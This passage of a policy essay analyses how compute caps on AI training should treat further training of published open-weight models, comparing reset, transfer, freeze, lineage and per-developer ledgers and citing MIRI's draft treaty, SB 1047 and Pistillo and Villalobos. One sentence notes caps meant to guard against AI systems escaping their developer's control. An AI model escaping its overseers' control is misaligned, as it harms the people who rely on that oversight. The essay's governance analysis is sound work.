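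That helps the defenders of reset, because a long chain gives much less advantage over a newcomer than n × K suggests. It helps less if the cap is meant to hold capability down, because what a newcomer can achieve with a single run of K is improving too. The calculation also treats every FLOP in the chain alike. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* suggests that reasoning training on a strong base model adds more per FLOP than further pre-training. If so, B could gain more from using K on A's finished model than A would have gained from another K of pre-training.

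### A floor that keeps rising

A's model is already public when B starts, so the floor argument is a good reason to leave A's compute out of B's ledger. Once B publishes its model, that model becomes the floor, and C and every later developer can make the same argument just as soundly. The argument has no stopping point because it involves comparing each model only with the one before it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies or regulators need to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk against it. Otherwise, small increases can add up until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous system, which the report calls a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns especially against judging each open-weight release against the previous one. A dangerous open model stays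 available, as does everything people build on it. Tse and colleagues, who accept marginal-risk analysis, also caution that small increases can compound across releases that each look acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that, with a shifting baseline, total risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Resetting the ledger would make that more likely. The first and tenth firms' ledgers would each show at most 10^25 FLOP, even though the tenth firm's model had taken up to 10^26 FLOP to train. A regulator who read all ten ledgers would therefore find every firm compliant.

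The steps can also be large, because under reset B may add as much compute as the whole cap, more than A spent building the model. A regulator that sets a cap of 10^25 has presumably judged that a model trained from nothing with that much compute is tolerable. Allowing B to add another 10^25 to A's model requires a further judgement that 2×10^25 is tolerable too. The floor argument supports subtracting A's compute, but it doesn't establish how much B can safely add.

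### Checking releases instead

The defenders' best reply is that the floor rises only when someone publishes. If B's model is too dangerous for everyone to have, the regulator should stop B from publishing it, and limiting B's training is a clumsy way to do that. Regulators could let each continuer start from zero and check each model before release. The chain would end at the first model that failed the check. Someone could still continue training the last approved model in private, but the result could embody at most K more compute than that model.

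Developers already do something like this voluntarily. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a red line, a fixed outcome that developers treat as unacceptable. A fixed line solves the problem of the rising floor because developers test the tenth model in a chain against the same line as the first.

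Reset makes open models hard to test. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, because its behaviour on release day is a poor guide to that. Under reset, such a group would be allowed to use 10^25 FLOP on A's model. To test for that properly, A would have to use as much itself, which is more than it used to train the model and would take it far over its own cap. If A ran a smaller test, it could only guess what B could do with the remaining compute.

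A release check also does nothing about models that stay private. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would cap compute partly to guard against systems that escape their own developer's control, and such a system could do harm without being released. Anyone worried about that will care about the last firm in the chain, which can train up to K beyond the floor and never publish. And a regulator that could reliably test models for danger would have less need for a compute cap.

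Defenders can also point out that reset is easier to enforce. Under reset, an inspector needs to know only how many operations B's chips performed. Under transfer, the inspector also has to know which model B started from, and B has an incentive to name one with a small total. A limit of n × K that inspectors can verify may hold capability down better than a limit of K that firms can evade by lying about where their weights came from. The size of this advantage depends on how well regulators can trace weights by other means.

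Casper, Bailey and Schreier's seventh principle, on updating thresholds over time, offers a last resort. As published models improved, a regulator could lower the cap, K, so that each firm that continued training one added less compute. To hold B to the 10^24 FLOP it would have under transfer, the regulator would have to lower K to 10^24. The same cap would apply to firms that start from nothing, so a newcomer would get a ninth of the compute A used and could no longer train a model like A's.

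## The case for a separate, smaller allowance for further training

A freeze lets a regulator restrict firm B's further training without lowering the cap for new models, because each has its own limit. The regulator closes A's ledger at 9×10^24 FLOP on the day of release, keeps the cap for new models at 10^25 FLOP, and gives B a separate ledger with a lower limit, say 10^23 FLOP.

Supporters of a freeze accept the floor argument for a reset. They also agree with supporters of transfer that adding 10^25 FLOP to a model already near the cap is different from using 10^25 FLOP to train a new model from scratch.

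### Models that nobody can recall

The most detailed proposed freeze is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI. The treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs at 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

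The treaty freezes a model's ledger through its definition of post-training, which covers any run after pre-training and all training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. If a firm trained DeepSeek-V3 on another trillion tokens of web text, engineers would call this pre-training, but the treaty would count it as post-training and limit it to 10^23 FLOP. This avoids disputes about when pre-training ended.

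MIRI's example agreement includes a separate, smaller allowance for further training because many large models already exist. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had published weights. MIRI reasons that governments can't stop people from using those weights but can stop large modifications, which need a lot of chips. Transfer and reset both fit this situation badly. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, transfer would leave no room for further training of DeepSeek-V3, so even training it to improve its Welsh would be unlawful. Reset would let every firm add 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train the model. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, confirms that people could keep using older models and train them further up to the lower limit.

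The same limit would apply to developers that keep their weights private. xAI could use no more than 10^23 FLOP per run to train Grok 4 further, or 0.02% of the original compute.

A run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP still needs approval. The trainer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility must both approve in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints and pause the run. It can also exempt medical and other work that it judges safe, unless the United States or China objects. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

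Someone who continues training a model can't fit more operations into the allowance by using less precise numbers, either. The treaty counts the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit multiplication still counts as one full operation.

MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the allowance of 10^23 FLOP is worth about $100,000. That is plenty for most people who adapt models, but it would not cover the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero. That training took roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the base model's compute and six times the allowance.

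### Where the smaller number comes from

MIRI defends its cap of 10^24 FLOP with an analogy about driving towards a cliff in fog. It argues that because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, the limit should be well below today's frontier. This doesn't settle the size of the allowance, because further training starts from models that are already above the cap. MIRI recommends keeping capabilities below the existing frontier as a precaution, yet someone who adds 10^23 FLOP to the best older model may move slightly past that frontier. MIRI doesn't derive the 10^23 figure in the treaty's notes or the companion post. The figure is a tenth of the cap, and MIRI seems to have judged that a tenth is small.

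Pistillo and Villalobos do derive their figure, which is 15% of the base model's training compute. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining under another name, and they put the line at the smallest addition that measurably improves a model. They start from the scaling law in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, by which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15:

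loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

In the paper's data, the loss varies by about 1% through chance alone (one standard deviation). To be about 95% sure that a model has improved, an evaluator therefore needs the loss to fall by about 2%, to 0.98 of its old value. The compute has to grow by a factor x such that

x^(−0.15) = 0.98, so x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

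The calculation is easy to follow, but its 2% reflects the noise in a test and is unrelated to danger. If better testing halved the noise, the same reasoning would give an allowance of about 7%, though the models would be just as risky as before. The scaling law also describes pre-training, and most continued training is of a different kind. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, citing UL2R, a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. I would treat 15% as a reasonable way to tell large projects from small ones, which is roughly what they wanted it for.

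The test that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for a US reporting threshold is also only partly a freeze. Fine-tuning doesn't count if it uses less than 15% of the base model's compute, but once it passes 15%, all of it counts, along with the base model's compute. If A's model had used 9×10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^25, B could add up to 1.35×10^24 FLOP without counting any of it, compared with 10^24 under transfer. One more operation would bring B's ledger to over 1.035×10^25, above the cap. If A's model had used less than about 87% of the cap, the test would make no difference, since transfer would already leave B room for more than that 15%. In effect, the test is transfer with a cap up to 15% higher for base models near the limit.

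### California's line at 3×10^25

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used a fixed number, and for a different purpose, to set the thresholds that triggered a developer's duties. A model was "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. The new developer needed its own safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. Fine-tuning with less compute could produce a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that its derivatives didn't cause mass casualties or similar harm.

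So the line determined who was responsible, which an allowance under a cap doesn't do. That seems a sensible use for the line, because it is fair to hold a publisher responsible for what happens when someone spends a little on further training of its model, but much less fair after a stranger spends $30 million.

The drafting left odd gaps. The definition of a derivative covered fine-tuning up to 3×10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million, so on a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, even though the base model was covered.

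The larger gap was for models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one, which left out further training of a smaller model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that such training would not have counted. If one firm published a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and another added 9×10^25 more, the result would apparently not be covered despite a total of 1.8×10^26, while a model that one firm trained with 1.01×10^26 would be covered if it cost enough. A regulator could have argued that "trained using" more than 10^26 operations includes the operations of earlier trainers, but the separate fine-tuning clause makes that argument harder.

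An earlier draft of the bill would not have covered the case. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of any trained model, but only fine-tuning a covered model could produce a new covered one, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The May 2024 draft was more likely to cover the case. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it included models expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped that test before passing the bill in August.

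Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

The rescinded US export rule of January 2025 also had a separate limit for further training of open models.

### Fixed sums and shares

An allowance can be a fixed number of FLOP, as in MIRI's treaty, or a share of the base model's total, as in the 15% test. The EU uses a one-third share to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The choice between a fixed number and a share matters most for very large and very small base models.

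| Base model | Training compute, FLOP | 10^23 as a share of it | 15% of it | One third of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old small model | 10^22 | 1,000% | 1.5×10^21 | 3.3×10^21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | 3.3% | 4.5×10^23 | 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI | 5×10^24 | 2% | 7.5×10^23 | 1.7×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 0.3% | 5.7×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 |

The 6×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 would exceed MIRI's limit and the 15% limit, but fall well within the one-third limit.

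The argument for setting the allowance as a share of the original compute comes from the scaling law, under which adding 15% to any model's compute should cut its loss by about 2%. A fixed allowance has less effect on models trained with more compute. By the same formula, 10^23 FLOP cuts DeepSeek-V3's loss by about 0.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's by 0.04%. If the aim is to hold back the strongest open models, a fixed allowance is strictest where it should be. A share gives whoever continues Llama 3.1 405B almost thirteen times as much compute as whoever continues DeepSeek-V3, simply because Meta used more to train the original.

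An allowance set as a share of a model's original training compute also works badly for small models. Someone with a 10^22 FLOP model could add only 1.5×10^21 FLOP to it, yet could lawfully train a new model from scratch with the full cap, so a regulator would have to set a minimum allowance. A fixed allowance has a milder version of this problem. Under MIRI's treaty, a small model from 2022 gets the same 10^23 FLOP as a large one from 2025, while a new model gets 10^24, so the owner of the small model might as well train a new one.

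The fixed allowance is much easier to apply because B doesn't need to know how much compute A used. The two estimates for Kimi K3 would put a 15% allowance at either 1.5×10^24 or 3.2×10^24 FLOP, though that is still less uncertainty than under transfer.

Better algorithms weaken both kinds. MIRI's treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so in two years 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 9×10^23 today. The team has since moved towards a higher figure, and a December 2025 post on MIRI's blog suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier frontier may fall as much as 60-fold a year. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods and let officials lower the thresholds. Under a law without those powers, the regulator would need to keep cutting the allowance.

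### What happens when the allowance renews

None of these numbers limits the final model unless the rule also fixes what happens when B publishes. If each release closes the ledger and opens a new allowance for the next firm, the total grows with every step. Call the base total T. After n continuations with a fixed allowance a, the model can embody

T + n × a

and with an allowance that is a share s of the latest model's total,

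T × (1 + s)^n.

The fixed version grows in a straight line and the share compounds. With A's 9×10^24 FLOP as the base, the largest lawful totals are:

| Continuations | 10^23 each | 15% of the latest total | One third of the latest total | Reset, 10^25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1×10^24 | 1.0×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.9×10^25 |
| 8 | 9.8×10^24 | 2.8×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 | 8.9×10^25 |
| 16 | 1.1×10^25 | 8.4×10^25 | 9.0×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |

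An allowance of one third of the model's existing compute is tighter than reset for the first firm, but it compounds. If eight firms in a row each use the full allowance, they multiply the total by almost ten, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 9.99, which is slightly more than reset allows. After that, the one-third allowance is far looser than reset. Once the model embodies more than 3×10^25 FLOP, a third of it exceeds the whole cap. A renewable share therefore needs an absolute ceiling, or it will eventually permit continuations larger than any new model could lawfully be.

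Instead of setting a ceiling, the regulator could measure each firm's share against A's original total, however many firms have worked on the model since. Eight additions of one third would then give 3.3×10^25 rather than 9×10^25. Or it could grant one allowance to the whole lineage, so that B, C and everyone after them share a third of A's total and the model stops at 1.2×10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos lean towards adding up fine-tuning runs. They would apply the 15% test to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a firm couldn't avoid the test by splitting one large job into ten small ones. They don't specify whether the additions of separate firms combine, or whether the base for C's 15% is A's model or B's. If it is B's, and each firm adds 15%, the total doubles after five firms.

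Slow chains matter less than the table suggests, as they did under reset. If algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a chain of 15% additions needs five of them in that time just to keep the model level with newly trained ones. In practice, a chain of 10^23 additions to A's model would never keep up. But this depends on algorithms continuing to improve, which MIRI's treaty is meant to stop. If it succeeded, old compute would keep its value and a slow chain of small additions would matter more.

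### Whether MIRI's limits add up

Ten runs of 10^23 FLOP add up to 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest new run the treaty permits, and thirty would double the compute that went into DeepSeek's V3. Whether that is lawful depends on what the limit applies to.

The articles apply the smaller allowance to each run. Article IV bans any post-training run above 10^23 operations, and the definition of a training run, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither the definition nor the published articles on thresholds and training provide for adding runs together. The notes to Article II, however, describe Article IV's thresholds as the total operations used to train an AI. On that reading, two runs on one model, each just under the limit, would together breach it.

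MIRI's later writing does not resolve the ambiguity. The companion post on thresholds speaks of post-training older models "up to" the limit, which could mean each run or each model. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, repeats the numbers with no rule for repeated runs. In August, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project from MIRI's fellowship programme, again described the limit as one on runs and suggested further work on where the thresholds should be. The team closed a different loophole in April, when MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a memory limit for unregistered chip clusters. That limit makes it harder to hide one large run but does not restrict a series of small lawful ones.

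In practice, inspectors would probably stop the obvious version, in which a firm trains the same model ten times with 10^23 FLOP each time. The firm would need written approval from both countries for each run. Either inspector could refuse the second run, and the technical body could tell from the checkpoints that it was the same model. The treaty thus relies on officials' judgement to prevent what a limit on total FLOP could prevent, which may be fine while the United States and China both want the treaty to work.

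However, inspectors don't see training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A hundred runs just under that size would add up to about 10^24 FLOP, and none would need permission. They would take about two years on the 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep unregistered, so the hardware limit is the main constraint. A group could go faster by training copies in parallel and merging them.

A short rule would fix this by counting all post-training since the treaty took effect, by anyone, on any model descended from the same base. The coalition may not need a formal amendment, since its technical body can update most definitions unless the United States or China vetoes the change. But one developer could then use up the allowance for others. If B uses the full 10^23 to teach DeepSeek-V3 to write better Welsh and then publishes the result, C can't train B's version further. C can go back to the original, but would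 lose the improved Welsh. C would also need to know how much B used, so some of the record-keeping that a fixed allowance was meant to avoid would return, though only for the period since the freeze.

A fixed date has one clear advantage over closing the ledger at each release because it stops the floor from rising. If the starting point is whatever existed on the day the treaty took effect, C can't claim that B's model has raised it.

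### Work that falls outside the allowance

The smaller limit applies to published weights, so a firm that wants more compute has a reason to avoid using them. B could start from random weights and train a model on DeepSeek-V3's outputs. Under MIRI's treaty, that model would count as new and have a limit of 10^24, ten times the allowance.

Using an old model to teach a new one could save a lot of compute. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, reinforcement-learning agents that learned partly from expert agents needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Other work they cite found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier agent and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. These savings may not carry over to large language models. But DeepSeek-V3 took 3×10^24 FLOP, so a threefold saving would bring a model of the same quality within the limit. Pistillo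 and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when they count the compute behind such models. MIRI's inspectors could refuse to approve a distillation run, since the treaty treats data generation as one of the methods it can control.

Synthetic data raises a related problem even when B uses the published weights. The treaty defines training as a process that optimises a model's parameters. If B has the model write millions of solutions to mathematics problems, keeps the correct ones and then fine-tunes on them, only the fine-tuning clearly meets that definition. Reinforcement learning is similar but generates and learns from solutions in one process, so the attempts presumably count. B could therefore fit more training into 10^23 FLOP by generating the solutions in a separate job. The EU's recital avoids this by including synthetic data generation in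 the total.

Generating the data is also becoming cheap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year, and concludes that the cost of producing good worked reasoning for post-training is falling rapidly too. Depending on the method, his estimates range from 27-fold a year to about 32,000-fold, with the highest dominated by one outlier.

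A regulator could count the compute used to generate training data against the allowance, but it would first have to detect that use. Generating training data looks like any other use of a finished model, which the treaty permits. MIRI concedes that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

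## The case for counting by developer, and how the three units compare

Transfer, reset and the freeze differ over how much of A's training B should inherit along with the weights. A regulator can avoid deciding this by attaching the compute ledger to the organisation. Under a per-developer cap, each firm has one running total for all the training it does, whoever made the weights it starts from. B could use all of a 10^25 FLOP cap on A's model, on its own models, or on a mixture. If it uses 6×10^24 on A's model, it has 4×10^24 left for everything else. That is stricter than a reset under a per-run cap, where B could use another 10^25 the following week.

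### One account for everything a firm trains

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the fullest argument for regulating organisations. It discusses legal duties such as disclosure and risk management but doesn't propose a compute cap, so only part of its reasoning applies to one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a drug's maker does after shipping it rarely makes the drug riskier. A bank's safe products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking, because much of the danger depends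 on how a firm trains, guards and uses its models. The comparison gets weaker once a firm publishes its weights. The firm's internal processes can't affect the copies that other people hold, and those people can keep changing them.

The argument for counting by developer that best suits a cap concerns definitions. A rule about models needs a test for when a changed model becomes a new one, and developers fine-tune and combine models all the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan add several harder cases. A run may crash and restart from a checkpoint, leaving it unclear whether the lost compute counts. A training technique may fail. A model may discover the design of its successor, which may then need far less compute. With a ledger for each developer, the regulator can settle most of these cases by checking whether the firm performed the training operations and, if it did, counting them once.

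Counting by developer avoids some of the problems that transfer and the freeze have with published models. A developer that merges two descendants of A's model doesn't need to work out which training runs they share. A firm also gains no extra compute by training a new model on DeepSeek-V3's outputs instead of continuing to train V3's weights, because both count against the same budget. The regulator still has to decide whether generating synthetic data counts as training and, if a model learns continuously while it serves customers, how to separate the learning from the serving.

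*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, similarly suggests, for a different reason, that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and putting both through the same checks may waste effort. The paper leaves the details to others. When the weights are public, the two options cover different models. A family that included everything built on A's weights would be a lineage, with B's and C's models in it, while a developer's account holds only what that developer trained.

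### Auditing the money and counting the operations

Firms already record what they spend. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Based on those filings, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts one year of this spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai.

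An auditor would still have to convert dollars into FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under their formula, a bill of $1 million could represent anywhere from 1.8×10^23 to 8.3×10^23 FLOP. This estimate is good enough to tell whether a firm has passed $1 billion, but the range is far too wide to judge a firm close to a compute cap. Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a developer can lower one by raising the other, for example by paying people to write training data that a machine could generate. They also want developers to file itemised reports that an auditor can check.

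Operation counts would have to come from whoever runs the chips, which is often a company other than the developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it. A ledger that assigned compute to the chips' owners would list it under the wrong firms, so it has to assign compute to the customer.

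The regulator also has to decide how much of a firm's work to count. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's in the periods they studied. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took the rest. If A's final run of 9×10^24 FLOP were a similar share of its total compute, A would have used between 4×10^25 and 9.4×10^25 FLOP, four to nine times the cap. The true figure is probably lower, because experiments waste more chip time and so yield fewer FLOP per dollar. Even so, A could comply with a cap on final runs but be unable to meet the same cap on all its compute. In the rest of the example, the ledger counts only the training that went into each firm's finished model.

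A per-developer cap also needs a time period. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a budget for each actor that renews at regular intervals, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, or after an audit confirms that the actor did nothing prohibited. On-chip counters or a central allocation of cloud computing could enforce it. If a budget of 10^25 FLOP renewed every January, A could use one budget in December and the next in January on the same model, which would then embody 2×10^25 FLOP without anyone publishing anything. A rolling twelve-month total would prevent that, but the model could still embody 3×10^25 FLOP after three years. A lifetime budget would prevent this too, but it would force a successful firm to stop training for good, and its engineers could leave and found a new firm with an empty ledger.

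Barnett asked whether such budgets would slow the discovery of better training methods. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each. A cap as low as the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and he thinks even that overstates the effect, since researchers under a cap would use less compute. His estimates leave out failed experiments, which could be a large omission. A per-developer cap of 10^25 would therefore probably allow most of this research, and each new method would let the next developer to continue training a model get more from the same budget.

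### Subsidiaries, partners and new firms

A developer could get around a per-developer cap by creating ten subsidiaries and giving each a tenth of the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible when they misuse a company's separate legal identity. Bankruptcy judges sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They also expect evasion at the frontier to be easy to spot because so few firms operate there.

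That reply works less well for a cap. Their sample law applies to firms spending $1 billion a year, but reaching the limit of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $12 million to $56 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions, less than 6% of that. Many more firms could afford this, and most of them would be obscure. Some could also move abroad. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that spyware vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls.

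The wording of an ownership test matters too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set federal duties for frontier developers, adds up the spending of a developer and its affiliates. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, in each case "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary its parent owns directly, presumably because of a drafting slip.

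Ownership tests don't cover firms that cooperate without owning each other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran into this problem when designing limits for whole companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it suggests that the government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the split.

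The group saw that a company could leave compute uncounted by having an outside firm generate its training data or run its reinforcement-learning attempts. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Neither promise covers published weights, so a company could put a model online, wait for someone else to train it further, and download the better version for free.

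A limit set as a share also grows with the firm. A company with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP a month, so its 5% comes to roughly 6×10^24 a year, equal to B's whole continuation. A company with ten times the chips would be allowed ten times as much. The AI Futures Project may not object to this, since it wants to slow down the few leading American companies, but the shares would not hold any one firm to a fixed amount of compute.

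### The total across developers

Even if every firm reports honestly, a per-developer cap doesn't limit the number of developers. A hundred firms that each use 10^25 FLOP will use 10^27 between them. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the leading labs probably don't hold most of the world's AI compute, so limiting each of them would leave a great deal of compute elsewhere.

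The usual answer is a national total. A treaty could give each country a yearly sum of FLOP for its government to divide among developers. A country with a total of 10^27 could license a hundred firms at 10^25 each, or license fewer and reserve some for hospitals and universities. This requires knowing who holds the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but could assign the other 4.5 million only to China as a whole or to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 4.5×10^27 FLOP in a month, or 450 budgets of 10^25.

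The most important objection for open weights is that the publisher's count stops while others keep improving its model. A's ledger stands at 9×10^24 FLOP when it publishes, and it stays there after B and C each add 6×10^24. A can then download C's version and use its remaining 10^24 FLOP to train it further. The resulting model took 2.2×10^25 FLOP to train, but A's ledger shows exactly 10^25. This can happen even if none of the firms planned it.

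Defenders can say that A didn't do B's and C's work, and that the regulator counted that work against B and C. That fully answers the objection if the cap is meant to limit each organisation's own work, but not if it is meant to limit how capable any model becomes. Counting everything strangers do with A's model against A would be worse, because a rival could download the weights, run 10^24 operations on them and use up the rest of A's allowance.

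### The same three firms under each unit

The table applies a cap of 10^25 FLOP to the plans of A, B and C, assuming all the work falls within one budget period. The last column shows the outcome if A kept the weights private and did all three steps itself.

| The cap applies to | A trains, 9×10^24 | B continues, 6×10^24 | C continues, 6×10^24 | FLOP in the final model | If A did every step privately |
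|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each run | lawful | lawful | lawful | 2.1×10^25 | lawful, 2.1×10^25 |
| each lineage | lawful, 10^24 left | lawful only up to 10^24 | unlawful if B used its 10^24 | 10^25 | A must stop at 10^25 |
| each developer | lawful, A keeps 10^24 | lawful, B keeps 4×10^24 | lawful, C keeps 4×10^24 | 2.1×10^25 | A must stop at 10^25 |

Under a per-run cap, publication changes nothing in principle, because B's continuation is a new run, and so is A's if A does the same work in private. But this depends on when a run ends. A regulator might reasonably treat A's second step as a resumption of its first, and then A would have to stop at 10^25. If the regulator didn't treat B's continuation the same way, publication would matter.

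Under a per-lineage cap, a model's total training compute cannot exceed 10^25, whoever trains it. Releasing the weights only makes the limit harder to enforce, because one firm no longer holds all the records.

Publication changes the lawful outcome only when compute is counted by developer. By publishing, A moves all later training onto other firms' accounts, and the final model contains 1.1×10^25 FLOP more training compute than A could lawfully have put into it alone. Each further firm can add up to 10^25 FLOP, so the ceiling for a chain of n firms is n × K, the same as under reset. A per-developer cap is therefore a form of reset for the model, except that each firm can use its budget only once per period.

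### Combining the units

Several laws already combine a test for the model with a test for the developer. California's law on frontier AI covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with further requirements for those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. New York and Illinois have adopted the same design, Maldonado reports. The proposed FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 line and add a developer test covering the previous 36 months, which the regulator would recalculate monthly. A developer would count as large if it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The strictest tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and then went to committee,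 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

These combinations narrow the law because a firm has to meet both tests before the heavier duties apply, so a small company with a large model does not face them. Combining caps has the opposite effect, because a firm under two limits must stop at whichever it reaches first.

Per-lineage and per-developer caps work well together. A lineage cap alone doesn't stop a firm from training one variant of A's model after another, but a budget of 10^25 FLOP per developer would stop it after ten variants of 10^24 FLOP each. The budget also limits the damage if B lies about where its weights came from. With only a lineage cap, B could claim for every run that A's model was its own work from an earlier period, or that it started from nothing, and never reach a limit. Adding the developer budget holds B to 10^25 FLOP per period. A regulator could also set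 a smaller allowance within each budget for continuing published models, similar to a freeze.

Hundreds of separate firms could still continue the same model in different directions, and only a limit on the total would restrain them. Several of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare approach this by pairing a limit on total FLOP with a limit on FLOP per second, which restricts how many chips a group can use together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could split a run into sub-tasks that each obey a limit on cluster size but together exceed the compute threshold, so it recommends tracking total compute over time as well. A limit on FLOP per second, in turn, caps how much compute a firm can use even if it hides its totals. Barnett's example limit of 5,000 trillion operations a second, about five H100s, allows at most 1.6×10^23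 FLOP a year.

Aguirre combines the units differently. His limit of 10^27 FLOP applies to compute summed across a model's lineage, and he would also require companies operating in the United States to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Whoever holds the hardware would report the computation it performed. Regulators would then have two records of the same work from parties with different interests, and a developer that continued training an existing model but left out the base model's compute would at least have to account for its own chips.

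MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which combined limits on single ships with national totals. The treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and the American and British battleship fleets to 525,000 tons each, with smaller totals for Japan, France and Italy. It also forbade members to give or sell warships to another country's navy, since a transferred ship would have left one nation's total and strengthened another's fleet. Publishing a model's weights gives every country a copy at once, while the publisher keeps its own. A treaty with national compute totals would therefore need its own rule for published models, either counting a foreign model's compute toward a country's total when one of its firms continues training it, or restricting publication.

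## What EU, California and New York law do when a model is built on another's weights

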